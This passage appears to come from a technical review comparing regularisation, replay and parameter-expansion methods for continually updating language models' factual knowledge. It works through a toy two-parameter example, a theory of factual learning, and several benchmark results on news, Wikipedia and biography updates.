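The three families show similar strengths and weaknesses on unlabelled and labelled images. Masip and colleagues report that parameter penalties sometimes improve retention but make it harder to learn new material. They describe replay as an important part of many successful systems, although it requires extra storage and compute. Freezing parameters protects old knowledge but limits what the model can learn. LoRA is a better compromise, but it still limits learning. Apart from work on models that combine images and text, most of these experiments used small networks and datasets.

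## What theory predicts for each family

The image experiments favour replay over parameter penalties, but the reasons may not apply to text. This section first uses a problem small enough to solve by hand to show what each family can achieve in principle. It then turns to a recent theory of how language models learn facts, which is more relevant to text.

### Two parameters and two losses

Suppose a model has two parameters, θ₁ and θ₂, which both start at 0. The loss on the old data is ½(θ₁ + θ₂)², which is zero whenever θ₂ = −θ₁. The loss on the new data is ½(θ₁ − 1)², which is zero whenever θ₁ = 1, regardless of θ₂. Both losses are zero at (1, −1), so the model has enough capacity to fit both datasets, and any remaining loss is due to the method.

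Plain continued training raises θ₁ to 1 and leaves θ₂ unchanged, because the new loss has no slope in the θ₂ direction. It ends at (1, 0), where the old loss is 0.5. *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* (2022) gives the general rule that, in linear models with more parameters than they need, training on a new task moves the parameters to the nearest point that solves it, whatever the old tasks required.

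Replay minimises a weighted sum of the two losses. Only (1, −1) makes both losses zero, so training converges to that point for any replay share between 0 and 1. The share still affects the path training takes, as these results for gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 show.

| Replay share | Highest old loss on the way | Steps until both losses are below 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | Never |
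| 5% | 0.34 | About 410 |
| 20% | 0.16 | About 120 |
| 50% | 0.04 | About 85 |

With little replay, the new data quickly moves θ₁ while the old data slowly adjusts θ₂ to compensate. A developer who stopped the run with 5 per cent replay after 30 steps would find a loss of 0.34 on the old data, not far below the 0.46 of plain training, and might conclude that replay barely works.

A-GEM, which uses old gradients only to correct harmful steps, does almost as well. The old gradient is zero at the start, so A-GEM does not correct the first step, which moves the parameters to (0.1, 0). Every later step moves the two parameters by equal amounts in opposite directions, and training ends at (1, −0.9) with an old loss of 0.005.

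How well EWC works depends on how much of the old loss's curvature it keeps. All four entries of the full curvature matrix are 1. The usual diagonal version keeps only the two diagonal entries, which give each parameter an importance of 1. With λ = 1, it minimises ½(θ₁ − 1)² + ½θ₁² + ½θ₂² and ends at (0.5, 0). Lowering θ₂ would make up for raising θ₁, but only the discarded entries captured this, so EWC penalises the one change that would help. Changing λ doesn't fix this, because it only moves the end point along the line between (1, 0) and (0, 0). The two importances are equal, so EWC does no better here than a plain L2 penalty.

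With the full matrix, the penalty is (λ/2)(θ₁ + θ₂)², which is λ times the old loss. EWC then reaches (1, −1) for any positive λ, just as replay does. A full matrix is far too large to store for a real model, but this one is the outer product of the vector (1, 1) with itself, so two numbers describe it. Wang, Gupta and colleagues used the same kind of rank-one matrix in their image generator. A rank-one matrix is much less likely to fit a language model, whose curvature combines contributions from many kinds of text.

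Parameter expansion freezes θ₁ and θ₂ at 0 and adds a new parameter θ₃ to θ₁ wherever the model uses θ₁. Training on the new data sets θ₃ to 1.

| Method | End point | Old loss | New loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain continued training | (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0 |
| EWC, diagonal, λ = 1 | (0.5, 0) | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| EWC, full matrix | (1, −1) | 0 | 0 |
| Replay, any share | (1, −1) | 0 | 0 |
| Added parameter, off for old inputs | (0, 0), θ₃ = 1 | 0 | 0 |
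| Added parameter, always on | (0, 0), θ₃ = 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

The added parameter solves both problems only if the model switches it off for old inputs. The one exception is that if θ₃ raised θ₁ and lowered θ₂ by the same amount, it could stay on everywhere without harm. *PLATE* (2026) makes the more general point that the worst forgetting an adapter can cause depends on the old loss's curvature along the directions in which the adapter can move the model. Flat directions are hard to find because that curvature is hard to estimate reliably without old data.

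### Where the example is too simple

The old loss in the example is quadratic, so a penalty with the full matrix reproduces it exactly. Yin, Farajtabar and colleagues (2020), in *Optimization and Generalization of Regularization-Based Continual Learning*, identify three sources of error in the general case: inaccuracy in the estimated curvature, the distance the parameters move, and how quickly the curvature changes along the way. They prove that a gradient step on the penalised loss also lowers the true average loss, provided that the gradient is large compared with the resulting errors and the learning rate is small enough. For diagonal EWC in the example, this guarantee no longer holds once θ₁ reaches one third. All three sources of error are present in a language model, and the distance the parameters move grows with the size of the update.

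*NORACL* (2026) follows a derivation by Kirkpatrick and colleagues and concludes that, under EWC, the share of each new task that a fixed-size network can store falls as a power of the number of tasks. This decline is the theoretical case for adding parameters. To illustrate it, suppose the original data and every monthly update each add 1 to a parameter's importance, and λ is 1. The first update moves that parameter half of the way to its new optimum, but the twelfth moves it only one thirteenth of the way.

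*Provable Effects of Data Replay in Continual Learning* (2026) proves that a model can forget an old task even when it replays all its earlier data, if the accumulated noise from later tasks outweighs the old task's signal. A fact that appears in very few documents has a weak signal in this sense.

The example also assumes that old and new data are compatible. Suppose instead that the new loss is ½(θ₁ + θ₂ − 1)², so that the same input now has a different correct answer, as when Ronaldo changes clubs. Plain continued training brings the sum θ₁ + θ₂ to the correct value of 1. Each of the other methods impedes this correction in much the same way that it limits forgetting. With a replay share of 20 per cent the sum settles at 0.8, and with diagonal EWC and λ = 1 it settles at 0.67. An added parameter that is off for old inputs is also off for the new ones, which are identical, so the model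 gives the outdated answer.

### A theory of factual learning

*Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (Wang, Shang and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of analysis to a very small transformer. It represents each fact as a subject (such as a person), a relation ("majored in") and an object ("Math"). The subject takes several tokens, the relation is a template of ordinary words, and the object is a single token that the model has to predict.

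Wang and colleagues analyse a transformer with one layer, one attention head and no feed-forward network. Its attention is linear, so the attention weights do not have to sum to 1. Two sets of numbers describe the whole model: zₛ is the attention weight of token s, and yₒₛ is the token's support for object o. An object's score is the sum of zₛyₒₛ over the tokens in the prompt. In the paper's example, "John" has an attention weight of 0.2 and a support of −0.8 for "Math", so it lowers the score of "Math" by 0.16. Wang and colleagues also assume that attention changes much more slowly than the supports, so they treat it as fixed while the model learns facts.

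Let yₛ be the vector of token s's supports for all objects. For any training text there is a target vector uₛ at which the model's predictions match the frequencies in that text. The theorem describes the error eₛ = yₛ − uₛ after T steps:

eₛ(T) ≈ [∏ₜ (I − ηzₛδₛ(t)H(t))] eₛ(0) + Σₜ ηzₛδₛ(t) [∏_{τ>t} (I − ηzₛδₛ(τ)H(τ))] ξ(t)

Here η is the learning rate, I is the identity matrix and δₛ(t) is the number of times token s occurs in the example at step t. H(t) is the matrix of slopes of the softmax at the best possible prediction, and ξ(t) is the difference between that prediction and the actual answer in the example. The first term shrinks the initial error a little each time the token appears. The second adds noise from individual examples, so the supports keep oscillating around the target.

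When an update begins, the targets change to match the new text. The old associations then remain only in the initial error eₛ(0), which training removes. If each appearance of a token removes 1 per cent of the error, less than 1 per cent is left after 500 appearances. The theory therefore predicts that plain continued training will eventually erase the old facts completely. The exception is a token that never appears in the new text, because its δₛ is always zero and its associations do not change. The model forgets old facts through the tokens they share with new ones, such as a common first name or the words of a template.

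Replay changes the target frequencies to α times the old ones plus (1 − α) times the new ones, where α is the replay share. If a first name always went with "Law" in the old text and "Physics" in the new, a 10 per cent replay share gives targets of 10 per cent for "Law" and 90 per cent for "Physics", and the model can use the rest of the name to tell the two people apart. Wang and colleagues argue that replay also increases the oscillation and that this further strengthens old knowledge, but their experiments do not separate this effect from the change of target.

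They are much more pessimistic about penalties such as EWC, arguing that a penalty changes how fast the model converges but not where it converges, so it slows forgetting without preventing it.

### Do penalties only slow forgetting?

This conclusion does not hold for every quadratic penalty. In the two-parameter example, EWC moved the end point from (1, 0) to (0.5, 0), and further training would not move it. *Fixed Design Analysis of Regularization-Based Continual Learning* (2023) derives the same effect for an L2 penalty in linear regression. For a single support with importance w and penalty coefficient k, the end point depends on how large kw is relative to h, the curvature of the new loss. If the two are equal, the support stops halfway between its old and new targets. If kw is 1 per cent of h, the support travels 99 per cent of the way to the new target, so the penalty barely changes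 the result. The conclusion therefore holds only if kw is tiny compared with h.

Wang and colleagues' own equation for penalised training includes a term that pulls the supports back towards their old values, and they acknowledge that k controls a trade-off between old and new knowledge. They set the pull-back term aside because they believe it depends on the smallest importance among a token's supports, and that some importances will always be negligible.

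That condition is too strict. In the two-parameter example, the full matrix gives the direction (1, −1) zero importance, yet EWC with that matrix forgets nothing because moving in that direction does no harm. Low importance is a problem only when old predictions depend on the parameters that have it. This is quite plausible for memorised facts, for two reasons.

Fisher information, which EWC uses to measure each parameter's importance, falls as a model becomes more confident. *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning* (Liu and Chang, 2026) shows that these importances nearly vanish when a classifier gives the correct answer a probability close to 1. For example, if a language model chooses between two answers and gives the right one a probability of 0.9999, the Fisher information of that answer's score is only 0.0001. If an update then lowers the score by 12, EWC's quadratic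 formula predicts that the loss will rise by 0.007 nats, but it rises by 2.85. Liu and Chang reverse the sign of every score while computing the importances, so that a confident correct answer produces a large gradient. This improved EWC on image classification and on instruction tuning with images and text, but they did not test it on continual pretraining.

Rarity has a similar effect because EWC averages importance over the old text. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) points out that averaging curvature over data emphasises directions that matter consistently. A parameter with an importance of 1 in one passage out of a million and 0 in the rest has an average importance of 0.000001.

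Measurements confirm that importance is very unevenly distributed across parameters. *Information Guided Regularization for Fine-tuning Language Models* (Sharma, Muralidhar and colleagues, 2024) found that only a tiny fraction of the parameters in BERT, GPT-2 and T5 had high Fisher scores. In BERT, disturbing the top 0.25 per cent distorted the loss about as much as disturbing the top 40 per cent. *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher* (Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng, 2026) measured the Fisher information of Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the model's own answers to mathematics problems. The reported averages imply that 0.05 per cent of the parameters held about 80 per cent of the total Fisher information. The lowest 95 per cent still averaged about a twelfth of the overall mean. A developer could protect these parameters by raising λ, but this would hold the most important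 ones almost fixed.

The argument is much weaker for grammar, common words and other patterns that occur throughout the old text, because their importances should remain high after averaging. It does not apply to a plain L2 penalty or to penalties on a model's outputs, which don't use importances. The theory is best read as predicting that EWC will protect rare, well-memorised facts badly.

### Biographies of invented people

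Wang and colleagues tested their predictions on biographies of 120,000 invented people, each with a birthday, birthplace, university, major and employer. Inventing the people guarantees that no new biography repeats an old fact. They trained Pythia-160M and Qwen2.5-0.5B on 100,000 people and then updated them on the other 20,000. Each person had five differently worded biographies for training and three more for testing. With only one training biography per person, Pythia predicted the first token of an attribute correctly in 15 per cent of new wordings, compared with 95 per cent with five.

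The EWC curves partly match the theory. A larger coefficient slowed forgetting early in the update, but the model still forgot the old facts. The table gives percentages at the end of training. First-token accuracy counts answers whose first token is right, and exact match counts those that are right in full.

| EWC coefficient | Pythia, old people, first token | Pythia, new people, exact match | Qwen, old people, first token | Qwen, new people, exact match |
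|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.1 | 68.5 | 25.2 | 65.2 |
| 1 million | 9.0 | 39.5 | 23.2 | 39.7 |
| 10 million | 9.1 | 9.7 | 12.6 | 18.6 |
| 100 million | 8.7 | 11.8 | 13.2 | 10.0 |

EWC may have failed here for a different reason from the one given. If its importances had been effectively zero, the penalty would have changed nothing. Instead, it greatly reduced how many complete new facts the models learned and saved none of the old ones. It seems more likely that the penalty restrained the wrong parameters, as the diagonal version does in the two-parameter example. The table also doesn't show where training would have converged, because Wang and colleagues stopped each run once first-token accuracy on the new people reached 90 per cent. They derived their prediction about penalties for a one-layer model but tested it on these multi-layer models instead.

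Replaying real biographies worked far better. With a replay share of 10 per cent, Qwen's first-token accuracy on the old people was 94.2 per cent, compared with 95.1 before the update and 25.2 after plain training. Its accuracy on the new people was 95.5 per cent, so replay did not impair learning of the new people. Raising the share to 33 per cent improved retention by less than one point.

This replay set had one biography for every old person, which is much better coverage than a developer could achieve with a pretraining corpus. A second, more informative set held two biographies each for half of the old people and none for the rest. At a 10 per cent share, the average accuracy on all the old people was 82.8 per cent. If the replayed half did as well as before, the other half must have scored about 72 per cent. Replay therefore seems to have protected many facts that were not in the replay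 set, though less well than those that were.

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) independently ran a similar experiment in *How do language models learn facts?*, using an eight-layer model with 44 million parameters. When they introduced new people, accuracy on the old ones collapsed within a few hundred steps, before the model had learned many new facts. Replay did not prevent this early drop, but it reduced the final loss and helped the model recover old facts. The two-parameter example behaves the same way when the replay share is small.

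Zucchet and colleagues also found that attention patterns changed very little during the update, which supports Wang and colleagues' decision to treat attention as fixed. They reproduced the main effects in a small network without attention, so the damage probably occurs in the feed-forward layers, where a transformer stores many of its associations. Wang and colleagues report that a pretrained model learns new facts faster than an untrained one, but Zucchet and colleagues found that it starts slowly because it has to unlearn confident, false predictions about people who weren't in its training data.

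### Choosing prompts for generated replay

Wang and colleagues also used their theory to design a form of generated replay called STOC. A second theorem predicts that a model will attend more to tokens that narrow down the possible answers, such as a surname, than to tokens that go with almost anything, such as "the". In their one-layer models, the correlation between a token's attention and how varied its answers were was below −0.8.

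STOC runs each new document through the model and averages the attention on each token across all layers and heads. A sliding window picks out a short snippet with high attention, and the old model continues the text from that snippet. The developer removes near-duplicates and mixes the remaining results into the update. Because the snippets come from the new text, they should prompt the model to recall old facts that share tokens with that text, which are the facts most at risk according to the theory. LAMOL instead starts every generated example from a special token.

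Wang and colleagues compared the two methods on Pythia, with random snippets as a control. They also varied whether they trained all parameters, only a rank-128 LoRA adapter, or everything above the first six layers. These are the first-token accuracies on old people at a replay share of 20 per cent.

| Source of generated text | All parameters | LoRA | First six layers frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
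| Random snippets | 16.6 | 11.6 | 21.0 |
| LAMOL | 20.5 | 11.5 | 22.8 |
| STOC | 49.8 | 47.0 | 55.7 |

First-token accuracy on the new people was between 93 and 95 per cent in all nine cases. STOC did better than random snippets, which shows that the choice of prompt matters. At a 10 per cent share, however, STOC's result fell to 22.0 per cent with all parameters trained, while freezing the first six layers kept it at 44.8 per cent.

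LoRA retained less than full training with every source of text. It also learned fewer complete facts about the new people, scoring 65 per cent on exact match under STOC, against 77 for full training. This agrees with the two-parameter example, in which an added parameter that stays on for old inputs protects nothing. Freezing the lower layers helped in every case, but Wang and colleagues concede that the theory does not explain why. Every arm also used replay, so the comparison does not show how well LoRA or freezing would work alone.

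On Qwen, STOC's lead over LAMOL almost disappeared. With all parameters trained and a replay share of 20 per cent, retention was 68.3 per cent for STOC and 65.8 per cent for LAMOL. Freezing the first 12 layers raised these figures to 70.2 and 68.8 per cent. Retention was 25.2 per cent with plain training and 94.9 per cent with real biographies, so both methods closed about three fifths of that gap with all parameters trained.

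Generated replay can do much better when there is less to remember. Marek and colleagues taught a transformer with 2 million parameters four simple operations on three-digit inputs, including adding, reversing and sorting, one after another. Replaying the model's own output eliminated forgetting. A model that has mastered such an operation can generate endless correct examples of it, but to rehearse the biographies fully, it would have to regenerate 500,000 separate facts correctly.

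On ordinary text, the samples can be strange. In one passage that Qwen generated for STOC, a fictitious crane is named after a fictitious species of crab. Such text may still help preserve the old model's predictions, but it cannot restore a fact that the model gets wrong when generating text. In tests on three sets of real facts, STOC improved the two models' accuracy on old knowledge by 1 to 11 points over plain training.

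Its largest test used one billion tokens of legal text. After plain training, a model with 1.7 billion parameters answered 23.6 per cent of the non-legal questions in MMLU correctly, slightly worse than guessing among four options. LAMOL raised this to 39.3 per cent and STOC to 42.5. Replay also helped on the legal questions, where plain training scored 24.0 per cent, LAMOL 28.9 and STOC 32.0. Plain training had probably damaged the model's general ability to answer exam questions, so its legal score could not reflect any law it had learned.

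## Head-to-head tests on updating facts

A year of news contains facts that replace some of what a model already knows, whereas invented biographies never contradict one another. Jang and colleagues were the first to compare all three families on updating facts, using a benchmark called Continual Knowledge Learning. They concluded that reliable updating requires parameter expansion, and rehearsal came last in their main test. Later comparisons support only part of that ranking.

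### A year of news

Jang and colleagues' main experiment used a 737-million-parameter version of T5 whose earlier training had ended with a May 2020 copy of Wikipedia. They continued its training on 221,779 news articles from May 2020 to April 2021, about 168 million tokens. They made four passes over the articles, training the model to fill in hidden names and dates, which concentrates the training on facts.

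The probes for unchanged facts cover 28 kinds of relation, such as a person's birthplace or a product's manufacturer. For the updated and new facts, paid workers turned recent news into fill-in-the-blank sentences, and hired experts searched the old web corpus for the answers. If the corpus gave a different answer, the probe tested an updated fact, such as Christine Lagarde replacing Mario Draghi as head of the European Central Bank. If it gave no answer, the probe tested a new fact, such as the amount Tesla had invested in bitcoin.

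RecAdam, with its fading penalty, represented regularisation, and Mix-Review represented rehearsal. The expansion methods were LoRA, K-Adapter and a small second encoder.

### The ratio of forgetting to learning

To combine the three scores, Jang and colleagues defined the ratio of forgotten facts to updated and acquired ones, or FUAR. For a single update it is

FUAR = max(0, fall on unchanged facts) / [max(0, rise on updated facts) + max(0, rise on new facts)]

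A lower ratio is better, and zero means the score on unchanged facts did not fall. If the model gains nothing, the ratio is undefined and counts as the worst result. The table gives exact-match scores in per cent, and their falls and rises in percentage points.

| Method | Unchanged | Updated | New | Forgotten | Gained | FUAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 24.17 | 1.62 | 1.88 | – | – | – |
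| Plain continued training | 12.89 | 10.17 | 3.77 | 11.28 | 10.44 | 1.08 |
| RecAdam | 13.20 | 12.55 | 4.02 | 10.97 | 13.07 | 0.84 |
| Mix-Review | 13.92 | 6.49 | 2.89 | 10.25 | 5.88 | 1.74 |
| LoRA | 16.58 | 12.77 | 4.52 | 7.59 | 13.79 | 0.55 |
| K-Adapter, two layers | 19.59 | 12.34 | 5.03 | 4.58 | 13.87 | 0.33 |
| Second encoder | 20.29 | 12.66 | 4.65 | 3.88 | 13.81 | 0.28 |

For plain training, the ratio is 11.28 / (8.55 + 1.89) = 1.08. For Mix-Review it is 10.25 / (4.87 + 1.01) = 1.74, and for the second encoder it is 3.88 / (11.04 + 2.77) = 0.28. Mix-Review forgot slightly less than plain training, but its ratio is worse because it learned only a little over half as much.

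Jang and colleagues describe FUAR as the number of old facts a model forgets for each new or updated fact it learns, but it is calculated from percentages of test sets that differ greatly in size. There are 17,474 probes for unchanged facts, 924 for updated ones and 797 for new ones. Plain training lost correct answers on about 1,970 probes and gained them on 94. The small sets also make some differences fragile, such as K-Adapter's lead over plain training on new facts, which is ten probes.

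The fall in exact-match scores may also overstate how much knowledge the models lost. Jang and colleagues fine-tuned each updated model on 11 datasets that draw on Wikipedia, including question answering and fact checking. On most of them, the model updated by plain training scored within about two points of the original model. On one dataset, which tests kinds of relation absent from the fine-tuning data, it scored 2.04, against 4.40 for the original. Fine-tuning may have restored access to facts that the model no longer produced when prompted directly, but it could also have retaught some of them.

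### Two updates and a smaller corpus

In a second experiment, Jang and colleagues split a random tenth of the news at November 2020. They trained the model for eight passes over the first part and then eight over the second. The table gives exact-match scores on unchanged facts and on news from each period.

| Method | Unchanged, after first update | Unchanged, after second | First-period news, after first update | First-period news, after second | Second-period news, after second |
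|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain continued training | 9.68 | 9.40 | 20.60 | 14.37 | 23.38 |
| RecAdam | 11.78 | 7.25 | 20.42 | 14.56 | 20.90 |
| Mix-Review | 16.13 | 13.20 | 15.88 | 17.20 | 16.92 |
| LoRA | 14.75 | 13.25 | 20.79 | 16.07 | 22.39 |
| K-Adapter, two layers | 19.11 | 15.78 | 20.60 | 16.07 | 23.38 |
| Second encoder | 17.08 | 14.66 | 18.90 | 15.31 | 20.40 |

K-Adapter now had the best FUAR, at 0.60, and LoRA (0.84) slightly beat the second encoder (0.87). Mix-Review's ratio was 1.47. But in this experiment the ratio counts only forgetting of the unchanged facts, not of the news from the first update. Mix-Review was the only method whose score on that news did not fall during the second update, and it finished with the highest score. The percentages imply 529 probes for the first period, so Mix-Review gained only seven correct answers, but plain training lost 33 and K-Adapter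 lost 24.

Splitting the news into two updates generally increased forgetting. K-Adapter scored 15.78 per cent on unchanged facts after the two updates, compared with 18.16 per cent when the model trained on both parts together for the same number of steps. Jang and colleagues suggest that one cause is the learning rate, which returned to its peak at the start of the second update.

They also report that repeating a small corpus is a critical cause of forgetting. With plain training, the score on unchanged facts was 12.89 after four passes over all the news, 11.86 after eight passes over a tenth of it, and 9.68 after eight passes over the first half of that tenth. The scores fell even though the second and third runs had only a fifth and a tenth as many steps as the first. The smaller corpora were also less varied, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of repetition. The pattern differed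 between methods. Across the same three runs, K-Adapter scored 19.59, 18.16 and 19.11, while Mix-Review's score rose from 13.92 to 14.36 and then 16.13, possibly because its old text diluted the repeated news.

### Freezing the encoder or adding weights

The T5 results are weaker evidence for adding parameters than they appear, because all three expansion methods froze only T5's encoder and still trained between 403 and 440 million parameters. Plain training, RecAdam and Mix-Review also trained the encoder.

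A fair test of the added weights would include a model with a frozen encoder and nothing added. The benchmark has no such model, but LoRA comes close because it adds only about 1 million parameters. Plain training lost 11.28 points on unchanged facts, LoRA 7.59 and the second encoder 3.88. LoRA achieved half of the second encoder's improvement in retention and scored slightly higher on updated facts. Freezing probably explains much of the gain. The larger modules may explain the rest, perhaps because they reduced how much the decoder had to change. But LoRA still alters the encoder's output, so this comparison can't show how much of the gain comes from freezing and how much from the added weights.

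The high learning rate also increased the advantage of expansion. In tests on a tenth of the news at the main experiment's rate, K-Adapter kept 5.3 points more on unchanged facts than plain training. At a rate ten times lower, the difference fell to 2.5 points, and both methods learned about the same amount of news.

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (*Carpe Diem*, 2023) found a similar pattern over six monthly Wikipedia updates. They used the same size of T5, again froze only the encoder for LoRA and K-Adapter, and fine-tuned every model to answer questions before testing it. After the last update, full training scored 3.11 per cent on unchanged facts, LoRA 4.37, K-Adapter 4.45 and the original model 5.17. K-Adapter's modules are much larger than LoRA's but brought hardly any further benefit.

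None of these methods corrected outdated knowledge well. On questions whose answers had changed by August, K-Adapter gave the current answer 2.70 per cent of the time and the outdated one 2.58 per cent. A separate system that retrieved Wikipedia passages before answering gave the current answer to 21.3 per cent of the questions. Kim and colleagues did not test a regularisation penalty or replay, so their results do not show how the three families compare.

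### A single version of rehearsal

In the T5 experiment, the evidence against rehearsal comes only from Mix-Review, which replays less old text as training goes on. Jang and colleagues took their settings from the original Mix-Review experiments, and those settings start with a large share of old text. If they applied the decay once per pass, that share would be 80 per cent in the first pass and still 58 per cent in the fourth. With a fixed number of training steps, this would leave much less training on the news, which would fit Mix-Review's poor scores on updated and new facts.

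The replayed text and the probes for unchanged facts both came from Wikipedia, so the text was relevant. Replaying it still did not protect those facts better, which counts against the method in this setting.

Their own experiment with GPT-2 reversed the ranking. GPT-2 is a decoder-only model, like most of today's text generators. They trained the 774-million-parameter version for eight passes on a tenth of the news, at a tenth of T5's learning rate. Before testing, they trained it for one pass on a few thousand similar questions to teach it the answer format, a step they call light-tuning.

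| Method on GPT-2 | Unchanged facts | Questions on recent news | FUAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 38.11 | 4.37 | – |
| Plain continued training | 35.88 | 5.79 | 1.58 |
| RecAdam | 35.50 | 5.79 | 1.84 |
| Mix-Review | 38.93 | 5.57 | 0 |
| LoRA | 37.99 | 6.23 | 0.06 |
| K-Adapter, two layers | 37.85 | 6.34 | 0.13 |

Mix-Review now came first, although LoRA and K-Adapter learned slightly more and forgot almost nothing. Jang and colleagues suspect that replay helped the model recover old facts during light-tuning. The architecture and learning rate had also changed, so it is unclear which of these reversed the ranking.

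Raising the learning rate to the level used for T5 left GPT-2 with lower scores on recent news than before the update under plain training, RecAdam and Mix-Review. GPT-2 still learned with LoRA and K-Adapter, probably because freezing all the original weights limited the damage.

### Monthly Wikipedia updates

Jang, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *TemporalWiki*, ran a longer test on the same GPT-2. They compared consecutive monthly copies of Wikipedia from August to December 2021 and trained only on the new or altered text, about 350 million tokens a month. They took probes from Wikidata, a database of facts linked to Wikipedia, and sorted them into changed and unchanged facts. This time Mix-Review used a fixed ratio of two old examples to one new one, a replay share of 67 per cent. LoRA and K-Adapter froze all of GPT-2's original weights.

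The table gives the average of the perplexities on changed and unchanged facts (lower is better) and the approximate training time for one update.

| Method | September | October | November | December | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 375 | 386 | 386 | 405 | 0 |
| All of Wikipedia each month | 370 | 413 | 360 | 408 | 24 |
| Changed text only | 347 | 373 | 416 | 378 | 2.5 |
| RecAdam | 306 | 341 | 389 | 379 | 4 |
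| Mix-Review | 306 | 388 | 373 | 319 | 6 |
| LoRA | 360 | 365 | 387 | 385 | 2 |
| K-Adapter | 319 | 332 | 329 | 354 | 2 |

RecAdam was narrowly best in September, K-Adapter in October and November, and Mix-Review in December. K-Adapter was the most consistent and among the fastest to update. The ranking changed so much between months that a lead in any one of them is weak evidence. Even so, Mix-Review's December result is hard to reconcile with the claim that rehearsal does worst. It had the lowest perplexity on both changed facts (323) and unchanged ones (314), although its updates took more than twice as long as training on the changed text alone.

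Too much replay can hold back learning. One model was trained on full monthly copies of Wikipedia, each containing about 92 per cent old text. In December, its perplexity on changed facts was 435, compared with 452 for the model that had received no updates and 365 for the one trained only on changed text.

In this test, the size of the added module did seem to matter. K-Adapter added 103 million parameters and had lower perplexity than LoRA on both kinds of facts in every month. Both methods froze the entire original model, so the GPT-2 results support adding capacity more directly than the T5 results do.

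The perplexities are high partly because the probes simply join a subject, relation and object into an unnatural phrase. After light-tuning, the researchers also scored each answer by the words it shared with the correct one. On this measure, Mix-Review, LoRA and K-Adapter retained more than plain training in December but learned less. All three scored between 6.8 and 6.9 on unchanged facts, level with the original model, while plain training scored 5.5. On changed facts, plain training had the best score, at 4.4, and the three methods scored 3.3 to 3.8.

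Seo, Lee and Yeo (*Train-Attention*, 2024) argue that the benchmark does not clearly separate learning from forgetting. Articles with altered text also contain evidence for many unchanged facts, so an update can rehearse the facts meant to measure forgetting. When they repeated the test with a newer model of 1.1 billion parameters, the scores for changed and unchanged facts tended to rise and fall together.

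### Papers and tweets

In *Lifelong Pretraining*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tested updating over a longer series of changes in subject and date, but measured how well a model could be fine-tuned afterwards, not which facts it could recall. They trained RoBERTa on research papers in biomedicine, computer science, materials science and physics, in that order. The replay method kept 100,000 examples and replayed a batch of them every ten steps. The table gives the loss on biomedical and physics text at the end of the sequence, and the score on a biomedical task after fine-tuning.

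| Method | Biomedical loss | Biomedical task | Physics loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain continued training | 1.654 | 82.1 | 1.381 |
| Online EWC | 1.655 | 81.8 | 1.388 |
| Replay | 1.737 | 82.7 | 1.391 |
| A separate adapter for each field | 1.417 | 83.3 | 1.554 |
| Output penalty with replay | 1.392 | 83.4 | 1.460 |

A version of EWC that keeps a running estimate of parameter importance had no measurable benefit. Adapters retained biomedicine well but learned physics less well, and they had the advantage that the field of each test was known. An LwF-style penalty for departing from the old model's outputs on both new and replayed text did best on biomedicine among the methods in the table. It combines regularisation with rehearsal, so its success isn't evidence for either family alone. It also took about 70 per cent longer to train than the plain method.

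Replay's high biomedical loss came mostly from its small memory. With batches of 2,048 examples, the three later updates drew about 2.5 million replayed examples from a store of only 100,000. When Jin and colleagues enlarged the store to 10 million, the biomedical loss fell to 1.438, close to the best method's loss, but the biomedical task score barely changed, at 82.9. The larger memory therefore improved the predictions that replay trained directly but did not make the model a better starting point for fine-tuning.

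They also updated RoBERTa on tweets from 2014, 2016, 2018 and 2020. In predicting 2020 hashtags, the original model scored 56.4, plain training 59.9, replay 59.6 and the output penalty with replay 60.5. When the new text was similar to the old, plain training produced most of the gain. Their main comparison on tweets did not include adapters or EWC.

### A single pass over the stream

In *Online Continual Knowledge Learning for Language Models*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2023) adapted the T5 benchmark to a stream that a model could read only once. They converted Wikidata facts from 2019 to 2023 into short sentences and questions. With a 222-million-parameter T5, Mix-Review scored highest whether or not the stream repeated facts. With repetition it scored 23.3 per cent, against 21.4 for plain training, 16.4 for LoRA and 13.6 for the second encoder, which had led the original benchmark.

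Without repetition, Mix-Review's lead was much smaller, at 15.4 against 15.1 for plain training. The lead did not come from better retention, since Mix-Review's score on the earlier questions fell by 4.5 points from one step of the stream to the next, while plain training's fell by 4.2. Nearly all the facts in this version change over time, so the test is a poor measure of whether a method preserves knowledge from the original training.

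Wu and colleagues attributed LoRA's poor result on the repetitive stream to its small number of trainable parameters. But with the 737-million-parameter T5 and no repetition, LoRA came first at 17.2 per cent, while K-Adapter scored 6.7 and the second encoder 8.6. The modules that start from random weights may have had too little time to learn in one pass, whereas LoRA starts from the original model's behaviour. The experiment largely failed with GPT-2, where most methods scored below the model that had received no update.

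### Later decoder-only models

Seo and colleagues built a clearer test on Llama2-7B, a decoder-only model with 7 billion parameters. They selected 500 facts that the model always got wrong and 500 unchanging facts that it always got right. They then trained it for up to 30 passes over short documents containing the facts it had got wrong, and tested it at the pass where it had learned the most.

| Method | Facts learned | Facts retained |
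|---|---|---|
| Plain training of a low-rank module | 11.5% | 81.7% |
| The same with RecAdam | 10.0% | 79.3% |
| The same with Mix-Review | 8.0% | 79.9% |
| K-Adapter | 12.6% | 99.8% |

K-Adapter retained nearly everything but had learned only one fact in eight after all 30 passes. The other methods trained LoRA modules on a compressed copy of the model, so even the baseline froze the original weights and used parameter expansion. RecAdam and Mix-Review were added to that baseline, and their poor results may not hold when all the weights are trained. Seo and colleagues consider a direct comparison with K-Adapter meaningless because the architectures differ.

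Their own method trains a second model to predict which tokens will be useful for later questions, then gives those tokens more weight in the loss. With this weighting, the language model learned 42.9 per cent of the new facts in four passes and retained 89.8 per cent of the old ones, a far larger improvement than switching from one family to another produced. The method had a considerable advantage, though, because the second model had trained on documents paired with the same kind of factual question as the test.

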